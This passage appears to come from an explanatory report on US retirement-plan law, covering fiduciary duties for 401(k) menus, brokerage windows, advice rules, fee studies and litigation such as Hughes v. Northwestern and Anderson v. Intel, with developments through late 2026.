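Some courts continued to treat a varied menu as nearly a complete answer to complaints about fees. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Loomis v. Exelon Corp* summarizes a 2011 decision in which the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over a plan with 32 investments at various prices, 24 of them mutual funds also open to the public. The Seventh Circuit also upheld the dismissal of a case against Northwestern University, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision.

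Northwestern's employees complained that their plans paid too much for record keeping, offered retail share classes when otherwise identical classes cost less, and included so many funds (more than 400 for much of the period) that participants were likely to be confused. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that the employees could have bought the low-cost funds they preferred, because those were on the menu too, and could have reduced their record-keeping costs by choosing cheaper investments.

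The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in January 2022 by a vote of 8–0, with Justice Barrett taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hughes v. Northwestern University*. Justice Sotomayor's opinion relied on *Tibble*. The Supreme Court's *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) requires fiduciaries to evaluate independently which investments belong on the menu, even when participants choose among them. Fiduciaries who do not remove an imprudent investment within a reasonable time breach their duty. The Seventh Circuit had focused on the duty to assemble a diverse menu and had treated meeting it as an excuse for failing other parts of the duty of prudence.

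In *Hughes*, the Supreme Court decided that good options on a menu do not excuse bad ones, but it did not decide whether Northwestern had been imprudent. The case was at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. The Court sent the case back for the Seventh Circuit to ask that question again, considering all the allegations together and the circumstances when the fiduciaries acted. It also told judges to respect the range of reasonable judgments that a fiduciary might make. The parties in *Anderson v. Intel* dispute what plaintiffs must allege about comparable funds.

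*Hughes* was a ruling on the duty of prudence, not on section 404(c). The duty of prudence determines whether a fiduciary committed a breach, while section 404(c) determines whether the fiduciary must pay for losses after one. A fiduciary could in principle accept everything in *Hughes* and still argue, as in *Unisys*, that an informed participant's choice caused the loss. But that argument is now harder to make. If a participant's freedom to avoid a bad fund does not make it prudent to offer the fund, a court needs some other reason to let that freedom excuse the fiduciary from paying for the loss.

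### Separating the two losses

In fee cases, a court can often calculate how much of a loss came from the menu. Suppose a worker keeps $100,000 for 20 years in a stock fund that earns 6 percent a year before fees. With an annual fee of 0.25 percent, the return is 5.75 percent, and the account grows to $100,000 × 1.0575²⁰, or about $305,900. With a fee of 0.75 percent, it grows to $100,000 × 1.0525²⁰, or about $278,300. The difference is about $27,700 before rounding. If the two fees belong to two share classes of one fund, and the committee offered only the expensive class, the worker could not have avoided that loss without giving up the fund.

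Now suppose the worker had bought a bond fund that earned 4 percent before fees.

| Investment | Balance with a 0.25% fee | Balance with a 0.75% fee | Lost to the higher fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock fund, 6% before fees | $305,900 | $278,300 | $27,700 |
| Bond fund, 4% before fees | $208,800 | $189,600 | $19,200 |

A worker with the expensive bond fund ends up with $116,300 less than one with the cheap stock fund. Of that gap, $97,100 comes from choosing bonds, and the worker bears that part under section 404(c). The other $19,200 comes from the committee's failure to get the lower price. The same method works when markets fall. If stocks lose 40 percent, the committee does not owe the worker for that loss, but it may owe the extra half a percent a year that the worker paid to own them.

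Real menus are often less clear. If a plan offers both a cheap fund and an expensive one with similar holdings, *Hughes* prevents a court from dismissing a worker's claim just because the worker could have picked the cheap one. But the committee may still be able to justify the higher price. In *Hecker*, the Seventh Circuit pointed out that the plaintiffs had not said in their complaint what services Deere's workers got for their fees. If the workers received extra investment advice, for example, retail prices may have been fair.

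### A proposed checklist for choosing funds

Fiduciaries have long complained that nobody can tell them in advance what a prudent selection looks like. In March 2026, the Labor Department proposed a partial answer, a safe harbor, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. As HedgeCo.Net (2026), in *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans*, explains, fiduciaries would have to consider six factors:

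- performance
- fees
- liquidity, or how readily the plan and its participants can get their money out
- valuation, or how someone arrives at a price for the assets
- benchmarks against which to compare performance
- complexity

The proposal's main purpose is to make it easier to offer private assets such as private equity, along with real estate and cryptocurrency, though its title refers to menu investments in general. Private equity poses particular liquidity and valuation problems because a stake in a private company may take years to sell and has no daily market price. According to HedgeCo.Net, fear of lawsuits has done much to keep such investments off 401(k) menus.

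The proposal drew thousands of comments. *CFPs, asset managers spar over DOL's 401(k) rule* (Sagalow, 2026) reports a clash between certified financial planners and the firms that would sell the new products. *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* (Antonelli, 2026), a commentary by a retirement researcher at Georgetown University, supports the safe harbor because it would give fiduciaries a firmer legal basis for evaluating private investments. The final version reached the White House for review on November 5, 2026. The department had not released the text by November 9, and apparently still had not by early December, so the six factors may yet change.

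The safe harbor would protect fiduciaries at an earlier point than section 404(c) does, because they would use it to argue that they had chosen the investment prudently and so had not breached a duty. It would give less protection to a committee that considered the six factors once and then stopped monitoring the fund, since *Tibble* requires regular review for as long as the fund stays on the menu.

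A separate department proposal in November 2026 would also tighten the rules on selection by restricting the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) considerations, according to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026). It would end a provision that lets fiduciaries use them to choose between two investments that serve the plan equally well. It would also end a provision on participants' preferences, so a committee would have less freedom to add a fund because workers had asked for it.

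The new safe harbor could be more vulnerable to challenge under *Loper Bright* than the 2010 amendment. Congress told the Labor Department to define participant control, but the statute's definition of prudence contains no similar instruction. Even if a court found the six factors sensible, it might decide that a committee had considered all of them and still chosen a fund no prudent expert would offer.

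## What happens when participants can go beyond the menu or ask for advice?

Many 401(k) plans, like Deere's, have a brokerage window for buying investments that are not on the menu. A participant opens a brokerage account within the plan, moves money into it and can then usually buy mutual funds, exchange-traded funds or individual stocks. The plan's committee does not vet these investments, and most lawyers think it doesn't have to. It is less clear who is responsible for the window itself.

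Brokerage windows are common, but few participants use them. *Understanding Brokerage Windows in Self-Directed Retirement Plans* (2021), the ERISA Advisory Council's report to the Secretary of Labor, collects figures from the large providers. A fifth of the plans Vanguard served had a window, as did 38 percent of those with at least 5,000 participants. A third of Vanguard's participants had access to a window, but fewer than 0.5 percent of all its participants used one. Fidelity reported a higher rate of use, about 2.9 percent.

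Fidelity participants who used a brokerage window had put an average of $256,000 into it, or 56 percent of their plan savings. Most of the Vanguard plans with a window set no limit on how much of an account could go into it, so a participant in those plans could put an entire account into a single stock.

### Two readings of the law

Lawyers who think that no duty applies to these investments start from the Labor Department's 1992 footnote, which called designating the menu a fiduciary function. They argue that fiduciaries who designate nothing have performed no fiduciary act. The 2010 amendment seems to support this argument, because it preserves the duty to select and monitor "designated investment alternatives", a term that excludes brokerage windows under the disclosure rule.

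This argument depends on inferring a rule from silence, and it leaves out the amendment's reference to service providers. A brokerage firm that runs a window is a service provider, so someone has to choose it with care even under the text used to support the first reading.

The other reading is that prudence and loyalty still govern whether fiduciaries offer a window and which provider they choose. The department's main statement on this came out of a failed attempt to go further. In May 2012, it told fiduciaries that they might have to treat an investment as part of the menu if enough participants bought it through a window. The threshold was five people in a plan with up to 500 participants and 1 percent in a larger one. In a plan of 10,000, the committee could have become responsible for a fund if a hundred workers bought it. The department also suggested, in a passage quoted by the law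 firm Groom, that fiduciaries might have to "designate a manageable number of investment alternatives".

Employers and their advisers understandably objected. Under section 404(c), a participant's choice relieves the fiduciary of responsibility, but here the choices of a few participants would have created it.

The Department of Labor replaced the passage within three months, in *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2012-02R* (2012). The bulletin accepts that a window is not a designated investment alternative and that a plan need not have any particular number of designated alternatives. But fiduciaries who offer a window still owe prudence and loyalty to the participants who use it, and must consider the "nature and quality of services" that come with it. The bulletin also warns that a fiduciary who designates no investments in order to avoid disclosure may be breaching those duties.

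The two readings are closer than they first appear, since neither requires a committee to vet every stock on the market, which would be as hopeless as reviewing in advance everything a user might ask of an open-ended AI agent. They differ, for example, when a committee picks a broker that charges $50 a trade even though an equally good broker charges nothing. A participant who pays $1,000 for twenty trades has no claim under the broadest version of the first reading, but can challenge the choice of broker under the second.

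The second reading is more persuasive because it follows *Howell*'s principle that section 404(c) covers only decisions the participant can make. Participants choose what to buy through the window, but usually not which firm runs it or what it charges. An employer, acting as a settlor, might try to avoid the problem by writing the window into the plan document. That could protect the decision to have a window, but probably not a careless choice of broker.

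### Plans with only a window

Some small employers offer plans with no menu. The ERISA Advisory Council heard that these plans usually have fewer than 100 employees, often fewer than 25, and cost less to administer. In some of them, each worker must also find a brokerage firm, and an inexperienced worker might give up and never join the plan. The council found no evidence that employers were using such plans to escape the disclosure rules, and its only recommendation was to study them further.

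The council also considered whether plans should have to warn participants that nobody monitors what they buy through a brokerage window. A majority thought the benefit too small to justify the cost, partly because large providers already give such warnings and window users tend to be older and better paid, with larger balances. A minority thought a short standard warning would be cheap enough to be worth considering.

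The majority's second reason is weaker than it looks. Income and age are rough proxies for knowing how to invest, and the trading records that the council collected from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab are mixed evidence of that knowledge. The most popular mutual funds were mainly cheap index funds, which is consistent with careful investing. But average trades per quarter rose from 5.8 in mid-2015 to 14 in mid-2020, and frequent trading is not usually a sign of skill.

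### When a long list is not a window

If an employer has no duty to vet investments offered through a brokerage window, it has a reason to call almost anything a brokerage window. Two 2020 decisions addressed this problem but left most of it unsolved.

In *Moitoso v. FMR*, former employees of Fidelity sued over the company's own 401(k) plan. The plan formally designated only two options. Participants could also buy Fidelity's mutual funds on one platform and other companies' funds on another, and most of the plan's money was in the Fidelity funds. The fiduciaries monitored neither platform, because the plan document directed them to monitor only the designated options.

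The federal court in Massachusetts was "hesitant to state unequivocally" whether fiduciaries must monitor a true brokerage window, but it decided that the platform for Fidelity's funds was not one. October Three's *Fiduciary obligations with respect to a brokerage window* explains that the platform offered only the products of Fidelity, the employer. These had earlier been on the formal menu, and participants reached them through the plan's ordinary website. Fidelity could therefore be liable for failing to monitor them. The case for a duty was unusually strong on these facts because Fidelity made money from the funds that nobody was monitoring.

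*Ramos v. Banner Health* concerned a "mutual fund window" of 300 to 400 funds. The federal court in Colorado did not decide whether the fiduciaries had to monitor each fund, because the workers had not proved that a lack of monitoring cost them anything. The workers proposed to measure their losses by comparing their results with those of the plan's default target-date fund. The court objected that a careful fiduciary might have kept the window and reviewed its funds, and that some of the funds were suitable. The workers' expert also weakened their case by changing the damages estimate from $150 million to $140 million, then to $204 million and finally to $23 million.

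The objection about proof would remain even with a better expert. When a committee offers an expensive share class, a court can compare it with the cheaper one, but it has no such obvious comparison for nine investments that a participant picked out of thousands. A duty to monitor a brokerage window might therefore be very hard to enforce, even if courts recognized that duty.

### Cryptocurrency through the window

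In March 2022, the Labor Department told fiduciaries to use "extreme care" before adding cryptocurrency to a 401(k) menu. It cited volatile prices, the difficulty ordinary savers have in judging such assets, and problems of safekeeping, valuation and changing regulation. It also warned that fiduciaries who let participants buy cryptocurrency through brokerage windows should expect investigators to ask how this fit their duties of prudence and loyalty.

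That went well beyond the 2012 bulletin, which covered the services that come with a window, not particular assets inside it. But it had some logic. Fidelity lets employers block specific securities or whole types of security from their windows, according to the ERISA Advisory Council. A committee that can block an asset has some control over whether participants buy it, and under the reasoning of *Howell*, control brings responsibility. Taken to its conclusion, though, this argument would make fiduciaries responsible for everything they failed to block, which is close to the duty the department abandoned in July 2012.

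The Department of Labor withdrew the warning in May 2025, saying that ERISA contains no standard of "extreme care". In a March 2026 news release, it added that the warning had departed from its "decades-long approach" to fiduciaries' investment decisions. The withdrawal ended the threat of special investigations but did not settle the law. Participants can still sue, and a later administration could issue a new warning.

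The question matters more than it did in 2022 because US regulators approved exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin in January 2024. A participant with an unrestricted brokerage window can now buy shares in these funds much as they would buy a stock. The safe harbor proposed in the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) probably would not help a committee worried about such purchases, because it protects the selection of menu investments.

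### Adding an option because participants want it

Every employer that one trade group surveyed for the ERISA Advisory Council said it was considering a brokerage window because workers had asked for one. Workers also ask for particular funds, such as ones that follow Islamic law or avoid oil companies. A request alone has never justified putting a fund on the menu, since the committee must still find the fund prudent. The dispute is over whether a committee choosing among prudent funds may give any weight to what participants want.

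Under the Labor Department's 2022 rule, a fiduciary of a participant-directed plan did not breach the duty of loyalty solely by considering participants' preferences when choosing investments for the menu, as long as the choice was also prudent. The department's reasoning was partly financial, because people who like the menu may save more. Suppose an employer matches contributions up to 3 percent of pay, and a worker earning $60,000 stays out of the plan because it offers nothing they are willing to own. That worker loses $1,800 a year in matching contributions, far more than a small account would usually gain or lose from the choice between two sound funds.

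The November 2026 proposal would remove the provision, along with the tiebreaker for funds that serve the plan equally well. AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), an automated summary of the proposal, reports that the department thinks the provisions do not fit the best reading of ERISA and that fiduciaries could use them to disguise their own preferences. The worry about disguise is reasonable for the tiebreaker, which lets a committee choose which benefits to act on, but less convincing for participants' preferences, which a committee can document with a survey.

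Almazora reports that under the proposal an employer could keep an ESG fund with a record showing that the decision was based only on risk and return, although a department official expected such funds to be appropriate "very rarely". Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, therefore slightly overstates the proposal by describing it as prohibiting plans from considering ESG factors. A committee might similarly argue that a popular fund brings more workers into the plan and so serves their financial interests. It is unclear whether the department would accept that argument, since its position is that factors collateral to those interests should play no part at any stage of selection.

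The proposal would have little immediate effect. About 5 percent of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, Almazora notes, and those funds held less than 1 percent of plan assets on average. Reactions have nevertheless been strong. The Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, praised the proposal for "preserving neutrality", while the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow expressed "deep concern" in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026). Supporters of ESG funds can point to a median return of 4.9 percent in the first half of 2026, against 4 percent for traditional funds, but six months of returns is weak evidence about a retirement investment.

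The official's prediction also fits poorly with the department's approach to private assets and cryptocurrency. When the department announced the safe harbor in March, Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary, said that its "days of picking winners and losers are over".

The public has 60 days to comment, until January 25, 2027, and the 2022 rule remains in place for now. Congress voted to rescind that rule, but President Biden vetoed the measure. If the proposal becomes final, workers who want such funds may have to buy them through a window. That would respect their preferences but leave them less protected, because nobody would compare the funds' prices with those of competitors or remove funds that deteriorated.

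### Education and advice

A participant choosing among thirty funds on a menu, or thousands through a brokerage window, may want someone to say what to buy. A person who gives investment advice for pay can become a fiduciary under section 3(21), but providing education does not make someone a fiduciary.

A 1996 interpretive bulletin from the department treats four kinds of help as education rather than advice: information about the plan, general information about investing, model portfolios for hypothetical people, and worksheets or software that help participants estimate their needs. Telling the 63-year-old with $500,000 that people close to retirement often hold half their savings in bonds is education, but telling them to move $250,000 into the plan's bond fund is a recommendation. A model portfolio can name funds on the menu and still count as education if it explains that the plan may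 have others with similar risk and return.

A recommendation is still not enough to make someone a fiduciary. Under a 1975 regulation, a person who has no discretion over the plan's assets gives fiduciary advice only if the person

- recommends investments or advises on their value;
- does so regularly;
- does so under a mutual agreement or understanding with the plan or its participants;
- understands that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions; and
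- fits the advice to the particular needs of the plan or participant.

The biggest investment decision many workers make is whether to take their money out of the 401(k) plan when they retire, and the regularity requirement can leave one-time advice on that decision outside ERISA's fiduciary duty. A salesperson who meets a 63-year-old once and recommends moving a full $500,000 balance into an annuity may earn a large commission without becoming an ERISA fiduciary, though other laws on selling securities and insurance may apply.

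The department has tried twice to close the gap. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. A 2024 rule would have covered many one-time recommendations, but two federal courts in Texas blocked it that July, before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in November 2025. The 1975 test therefore still appears to apply in late 2026. Investment menus and overdue guidance on two recent retirement laws dominated the department's plans for this year, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Fiduciary Rules Top DOL's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, so a new advice rule does not seem to be its first concern.

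Some plans also let participants hand over the decision entirely by appointing an investment manager that the fiduciaries have approved. The manager then becomes responsible for investing that participant's account, as the Department of Labor explained in its 2012 bulletin. The plan's fiduciaries remain responsible for selecting and monitoring the manager.

### Advice from a certified computer model

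The firms best placed to advise participants are often the ones that sell the funds on the menu. If such a firm gives fiduciary advice and earns more when participants choose its own funds, it breaks ERISA's rules against self-dealing. Congress created an exemption in the Pension Protection Act of 2006, mainly in section 408(g) of ERISA, and the Department of Labor issued the final regulation, 29 CFR 2550.408g-1, in October 2011.

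The exemption offers two routes. Under one, the adviser's fees may not vary with the investments participants choose. Under the other, the fees may vary, but the advice must come from a computer model that meets design conditions, and an independent expert must certify the model before anyone uses it.

The model must apply generally accepted investment theories that take account of the past risks and returns of different kinds of assets, and it must factor in fees. Participants must also be asked about matters such as their age, retirement date, tolerance for risk, other assets and preferences, and the model must use any answers they give. It then produces a portfolio from the plan's own investments. It may not inappropriately favor funds that the adviser sells or that earn the adviser more. It generally has to consider the whole menu, but not investments available only through a brokerage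 window.

Suppose a menu has two nearly identical stock index funds. The adviser's own fund charges 0.40 percent a year and a competitor's charges 0.05 percent. On $200,000, the difference is $700 a year. It is hard to think of a reason, other than the adviser's income, for a model to steer participants to the more expensive fund.

The expert who certifies the model must have the technical skill to judge it, must not have developed it and must have no material ties to the adviser. The certificate must explain how the expert tested the model and disclose any limits placed on the testing methods. If the adviser later changes the model in a way that could affect whether it meets the conditions, the adviser needs a new certificate. Choosing the expert is a fiduciary act, so an adviser who shopped around for a lenient one could be in breach.

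Once the model is in use, an independent auditor must also check, at least once a year, whether the arrangement and the advice given under it complied with the rules. The auditor can work from a sample and must report to the adviser and to the plan fiduciary who authorized the arrangement. The adviser must give participants written notice of its fees and its ties to the funds, and it may act on a recommendation only if the participant directs it to.

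These safeguards deal mainly with bias, but an unbiased model can still give poor advice. In 2010, the department proposed to stop models from distinguishing between similar funds based on factors that could not be expected to last, such as a few years of good returns. This condition would have pushed models toward the cheapest funds, so firms that sell actively managed funds had a lot to lose from it. The department left the condition out of the final regulation. An expert can therefore certify a model that gives weight to past performance, if the method has enough support among investment professionals.

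The adviser is responsible for bad advice and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. The employer has no duty to monitor the specific advice any participant receives, and is not liable for it merely because it arranged the service. But it must select the adviser prudently and review that choice periodically. If the certified model told the 63-year-old to put everything into small-company stocks, the worker's claim would be against the adviser. The employer would be exposed to liability if, for example, it had ignored two audit reports that found the same fault.

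The number of plans that use certified models under section 408(g) is not publicly known, but it is probably small because most firms have easier ways to give advice. An adviser with no financial interest in participants' choices does not need the exemption, and one with level fees can qualify for it without a certified model. Even a fund company can often avoid needing the exemption. In 2001, the department told SunAmerica, a financial services firm, that it could offer computer-generated advice on a menu including its own funds if an independent financial expert controlled the recommendations. Congress left that opinion in force, so a company that gives up control of the model needs neither the certificate nor the annual audit.

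## Has the arrangement protected savers?

ERISA has protected 401(k) savers unevenly. Most plans have offered workers enough variety to spread their risk, but many have charged too much, and some fund companies that run plans have kept their own weak funds on the menu. Fees have since fallen a long way. It is hard to say how much the fiduciary duty contributed, because fees outside workplace plans fell too.

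### What menus cost

In *Beyond Diversification*, Ayres and Curtis (2015) studied 3,534 plans that held about $120 billion at the start of 2010. They used past returns to work out the best portfolio a worker could have built from each plan's investment menu. They adjusted the portfolios to the same level of risk and measured how much return workers lost to fees and to gaps in the menu. The average loss was about 1 percent of assets a year.

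| Source of the cost | Average cost per year | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap index funds | 0.22% | Unavoidable |
| Basic administration | 0.08% | Unavoidable |
| Higher fund fees on the menu | 0.38% | Fiduciaries' decisions |
| Extra administration fees | 0.05% | Fiduciaries' decisions |
| Too little variety | 0.06% | Fiduciaries' decisions |
| Choosing costlier funds than necessary | 0.20% | Participants' decisions |

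On a $100,000 account, the fiduciaries' decisions cost about $490 a year above the unavoidable minimum, and the worker's own choices cost another $200. Not all of the $490 reflects a breach, since a careful committee can have reasons to pay more than the lowest price. Savers lost only $60 to a lack of the variety that impressed the Seventh Circuit in *Hecker*.

In 16 percent of the plans, fees were high enough to cancel the tax advantage of a 401(k). A young worker with no employer match would have done better over 35 years in an ordinary taxable account, assuming equal returns before fees.

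Ayres and Curtis found no sign that expensive plans provided better service. Workers offered those plans were less likely to take part, and they contributed less. Plan size did not explain the differences in fees either. Even among the largest quarter of plans, excess fees in the most expensive tenth were nearly 0.7 percentage points higher than in the cheapest tenth. The sample has too few very small and very large plans, because the study had to leave out plans with investments other than mutual funds.

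The study also counted "dominated" funds, which cost far more than comparable funds and add almost nothing to a diversified portfolio. A fund counted as dominated if it made up less than 1 percent of the best portfolio available from its plan's menu and its fees were at least half a percentage point above the average for its type. The fee threshold fell to a quarter of a point above average if the menu included a fund of the same type that was at least half a point cheaper.

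In 52 percent of the plans, at least one fund was dominated, and dominated funds held 11.5 percent of the money in those plans. Over the next three years, their annual returns averaged more than 0.6 percentage points below those of other funds. Only 15 percent of the dominated funds were in a plan that also offered a much cheaper fund of the same type. Most counted as dominated because they were expensive by market standards, so a worker who wanted that kind of investment often had no cheaper fund to switch to.

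Workers do not reliably avoid bad funds even when they can. Ayres and Curtis cite research by Benartzi and Thaler, who found that investors tend to divide their money evenly among the funds on a menu. In a laboratory experiment by Fisch and Wilkinson-Ryan, people split their money between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. So some of the $200 that workers lost through their own choices probably also depended on which funds the committee had offered them.

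### Fund companies and their own funds

Many employers hire a fund company as the plan's trustee or record keeper, and that company's own funds often appear on the menu. In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016) tested whether these funds get special treatment. They collected the menus of 2,494 plans from filings for 1998 to 2009 and tracked which funds each plan added and removed.

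The MFS Capital Opportunities Fund is an example of this pattern. In 2003, it ranked in the bottom tenth of its type for the previous three years. It was on 22 menus at plans run by other companies and seven at plans run by MFS. In 2004, the other companies' plans removed it from ten menus, while the MFS plans removed it from only one.

Across the whole sample, a plan was 10 to 17 percentage points less likely to drop one of the very worst-performing funds if the fund belonged to the plan's trustee. For the best performers, the difference was close to zero. Participants did not correct for this by moving their money elsewhere. The trustees' weak funds went on to earn poor returns, so knowledge of a coming recovery does not explain why plans kept them.

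Among funds that stayed on menus, the trustees' own funds charged an average of 0.57 percent, against 0.94 percent for other companies' funds, according to the slides by Pool and colleagues. A committee that looked only at fees could have missed the problem. The sample ends before *Tibble*, so favoritism may be less common now. It also covers only plans that offered the employer's stock, which tend to belong to large public companies, so favoritism may be different in small plans.

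### Shorter menus and defaults

If workers spread their money over whatever is on the menu, removing funds should help them. Keim and Mitchell (2018), in *Simplifying Choices in Defined Contribution Retirement Plan Design*, studied a large employer that dropped nearly half of its funds. The workers who had held those funds ended up with cheaper portfolios that traded less, saving an estimated $9,400 or more each over 20 years. They also held less in stocks, which lowered their risk but may lower their returns too. The study covered only one employer, which removed funds with some care, and a committee that cut its menu at random might have done harm.

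Defaults have an even larger effect. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan in 1998. Unless they objected, it put 3 percent of their pay in a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. Of the employees hired under this system, 86 percent took part in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those hired the year before, who had had longer to sign up.

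More than half of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that almost nobody had picked before. Some of them would probably have saved more, or bought stocks, if they had had to choose. The default brought people into the plan but also left some of them saving too little for a comfortable retirement.

The usual default today is the target-date fund, which is a much better long-term investment than a money market fund. At Vanguard, roughly six in ten participants now hold only a single target-date fund. For them, the committee's choice of that fund matters more than the rest of the menu.

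### Who can enforce the duty

Section 409 makes fiduciaries personally liable for a plan's losses, and section 410 voids any agreement that relieves them of that liability. An employer therefore cannot make workers sign away their claims as a condition of joining the plan.

However, under the Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 2509*, a collection of interpretive bulletins, an employer or an insurer may cover what a fiduciary owes, because the plan still gets its money back. The plan itself may not cover it, since the workers would then be compensating themselves. A human resources manager who sits on the committee is therefore unlikely to lose a home because of a bad fund.

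Members of a committee cannot escape liability just by voting no or resigning in protest. In the Department of Labor's example, a board of trustees is about to approve a building contract without competitive bids. Trustees who object must take all reasonable and legal steps to stop it, such as preparing to ask a court for an injunction or notifying the department.

Section 502 lets participants, their beneficiaries, other fiduciaries and the Labor Department sue. ERISA covers about 837,000 retirement plans with more than $12 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). With that many plans, the department can investigate only a small share, so private lawyers do most of the enforcement, and they have to choose cases that pay.

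Ayres and Curtis found that fee problems were worst in small plans, but they argue that only the largest and most egregious plans are profitable to sue. Suppose two plans each overcharge savers by half a percent a year for six years, the period that ERISA generally allows a suit to cover. In a plan with $5 million, savers lose $150,000, and lawyers who take a third of the recovery get $50,000, which might not cover the cost of an expert witness. In a plan with $2 billion, savers lose $60 million and the lawyers get $20 million.

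They therefore proposed measures that do not depend on lawsuits. Every plan would have to offer a cheap default fund, and workers in plans that regulators labeled "high-cost" could move their savings to an individual account without a tax penalty. Workers would need professional advice or a passing grade on a financial literacy test to move more than a set share of their money out of the default fund. The test would be unpopular, but unlike disclosure, it would check whether workers understood the choice.

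Even a large plan is hard to sue if each worker must sue alone. The Fifth Circuit made group suits harder in *Langbecker*. In the first half of 2026, the Fourth Circuit undid the certification of a class of participants in a Genworth Financial plan, according to Law360's *5 Big ERISA Litigation Developments From 2026's First Half*.

Some employers have also written arbitration clauses into their plans, usually with a ban on class claims. The Ninth Circuit enforced one against a worker in *Dorman v. Charles Schwab* (2019). Other courts accept arbitration but reject clauses that stop a worker from seeking remedies for the whole plan, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Smith v. Board of Directors of Triad Manufacturing* (2021) and the Second Circuit did in *Cedeno v. Argent Trust* (2024). These courts have the better argument. If a committee overcharges 10,000 workers by $300 each, the plan has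 lost $3 million. If each worker can recover only their own $300 in a separate proceeding, few will try, and the committee will escape nearly all of that liability.

### What workers must show before they see the evidence

Most cases first face a motion to dismiss, as *Hughes* did. Courts judge prudence by how the committee made its decision, but at this stage the workers have usually seen only the result. The case may end there if the workers lose, but if they win, they can demand the committee's minutes and emails, and the employer's costs rise steeply.

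The Supreme Court's *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) made one type of claim easier to bring. ERISA prohibits a plan from dealing with certain connected parties, including its service providers, but exempts necessary services at a reasonable price. Cornell's employees said their plans had paid too much for record keeping. The appeals court ruled that they had to allege facts showing that the exemption did not apply. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the exemption is a defense that the fiduciary has to raise and prove.

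Nearly every plan pays a record keeper, so the ruling could let almost any participant's lawsuit survive a motion to dismiss. The Court recognized the danger and named tools judges can use against meritless claims, such as ordering the workers to answer the defense with specific facts. Justice Alito, in a concurring opinion, doubted that these would be enough.

*Anderson v. Intel* concerns claims of imprudence based on poor returns. After the 2008 financial crisis, Intel's plans put large parts of their custom-built funds into hedge funds, private equity and commodities. By the end of 2013, these made up as much as 36.71 percent of one fund. According to *ERISA Meaningful Benchmark Rule* (Poindexter, 2026), the funds did better than stock-heavy competitors in bad years and worse in the long market rise that followed.

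Workers sued over the weak returns. In May 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not compared Intel's funds with a "meaningful benchmark", an investment with similar aims and risks. Intel's funds aimed to reduce risk, but the workers had compared them with ordinary funds that held far more in stocks.

The rule has a sensible basis, because without some requirement of similarity a lawyer could sue over any past period by picking a fund that did better. Suppose a fund holds 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds in a year when stocks return 20 percent and bonds 2 percent. It earns 12.8 percent and trails an all-stock fund by 7.2 points, however carefully its managers worked. The American Benefits Council, an employers' group, warned that suits based on hindsight would be costly and would harm participants, according to PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council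 Urges Supreme Court to Reject ERISA Claims*. Intel also points to ERISA's text, which compares a fiduciary with a prudent person running an enterprise "with like aims".

The Labor Department, which can itself sue fiduciaries, supports Intel. It argued in a brief that a plan's investments doing worse than those outside the plan does not by itself suggest imprudence (described in PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case*).

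The workers call the rule a judge-made "solution in search of a problem" and a "poor proxy" for prudence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Workers Savage 401(k) Benchmark Rule in High Court Brief* (2026). Their best argument is that if a committee makes an investment no other plan has tried, the workers may have nothing similar to compare it with, so the strangest decisions become the hardest to challenge. AARP, which represents older Americans, objected to requiring a "near-identical benchmark", according to Bloomberg Law's *AARP Criticizes Rigid Take on 401(k) Benchmarks in SCOTUS Brief* (2026).

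The Ninth Circuit answered that a comparison fund must share the aims of the fund it is compared with but need not share its holdings, so a fund that reduced risk by other means might have been a valid comparison. The court also left room for workers to point to facts other than returns that suggest a careless process. Sidley's *Anderson v. Intel* notes that Judge Berzon stressed this point in a separate opinion. But those facts are often in the minutes, which workers cannot get until their case survives a motion to dismiss.

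Appeals courts have disagreed about how much workers must show when they sue over a plan's funds. The Eighth Circuit threw out a case in which a Wells Fargo employee had shown only that one Vanguard fund with a different strategy did better. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Sixth Circuit held in *Johnson v. Parker-Hannifin* that a benchmark can help but "is not required". The workers in that case had also alleged unusually high turnover in the funds' investments.

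Requiring a benchmark makes sense when poor returns are the only evidence, but it is harder to defend for fees. Ayres and Curtis point out that a committee can know a fund's price when it chooses the fund, while nobody can know its future return. A worker who shows that the plan bought a fund's expensive share class already has a perfect comparison in the cheaper class of the same fund. But a judge who demands a close match for record-keeping fees may be asking the worker for details of the service that only the employer has. Some courts already apply the benchmark test to fees, so the reasoning in *Anderson* could affect those cases too, and could matter more than who wins.

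The Supreme Court heard the case on October 6, 2026, and seemed likely to rule for Intel. Several justices indicated support for requiring meaningful comparisons, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*. The Court apparently had not ruled by early December. Rogers (2026) suggests in *The Supreme Court wants a benchmark. Savers should get the numbers* that employers who want a safe harbor's protection should publish a one-page report comparing their funds with benchmarks. That would at least force a committee to state what it considers a fair comparison before anyone sues.

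### What the lawsuits have changed

The lawsuits have recovered substantial sums. In 2015, Lockheed Martin settled a case over its 401(k) plans for $62 million and Boeing settled one for $57 million. A settlement does not establish that anyone breached a duty, because an employer may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The lawyers' fees also reduce the amount workers receive.

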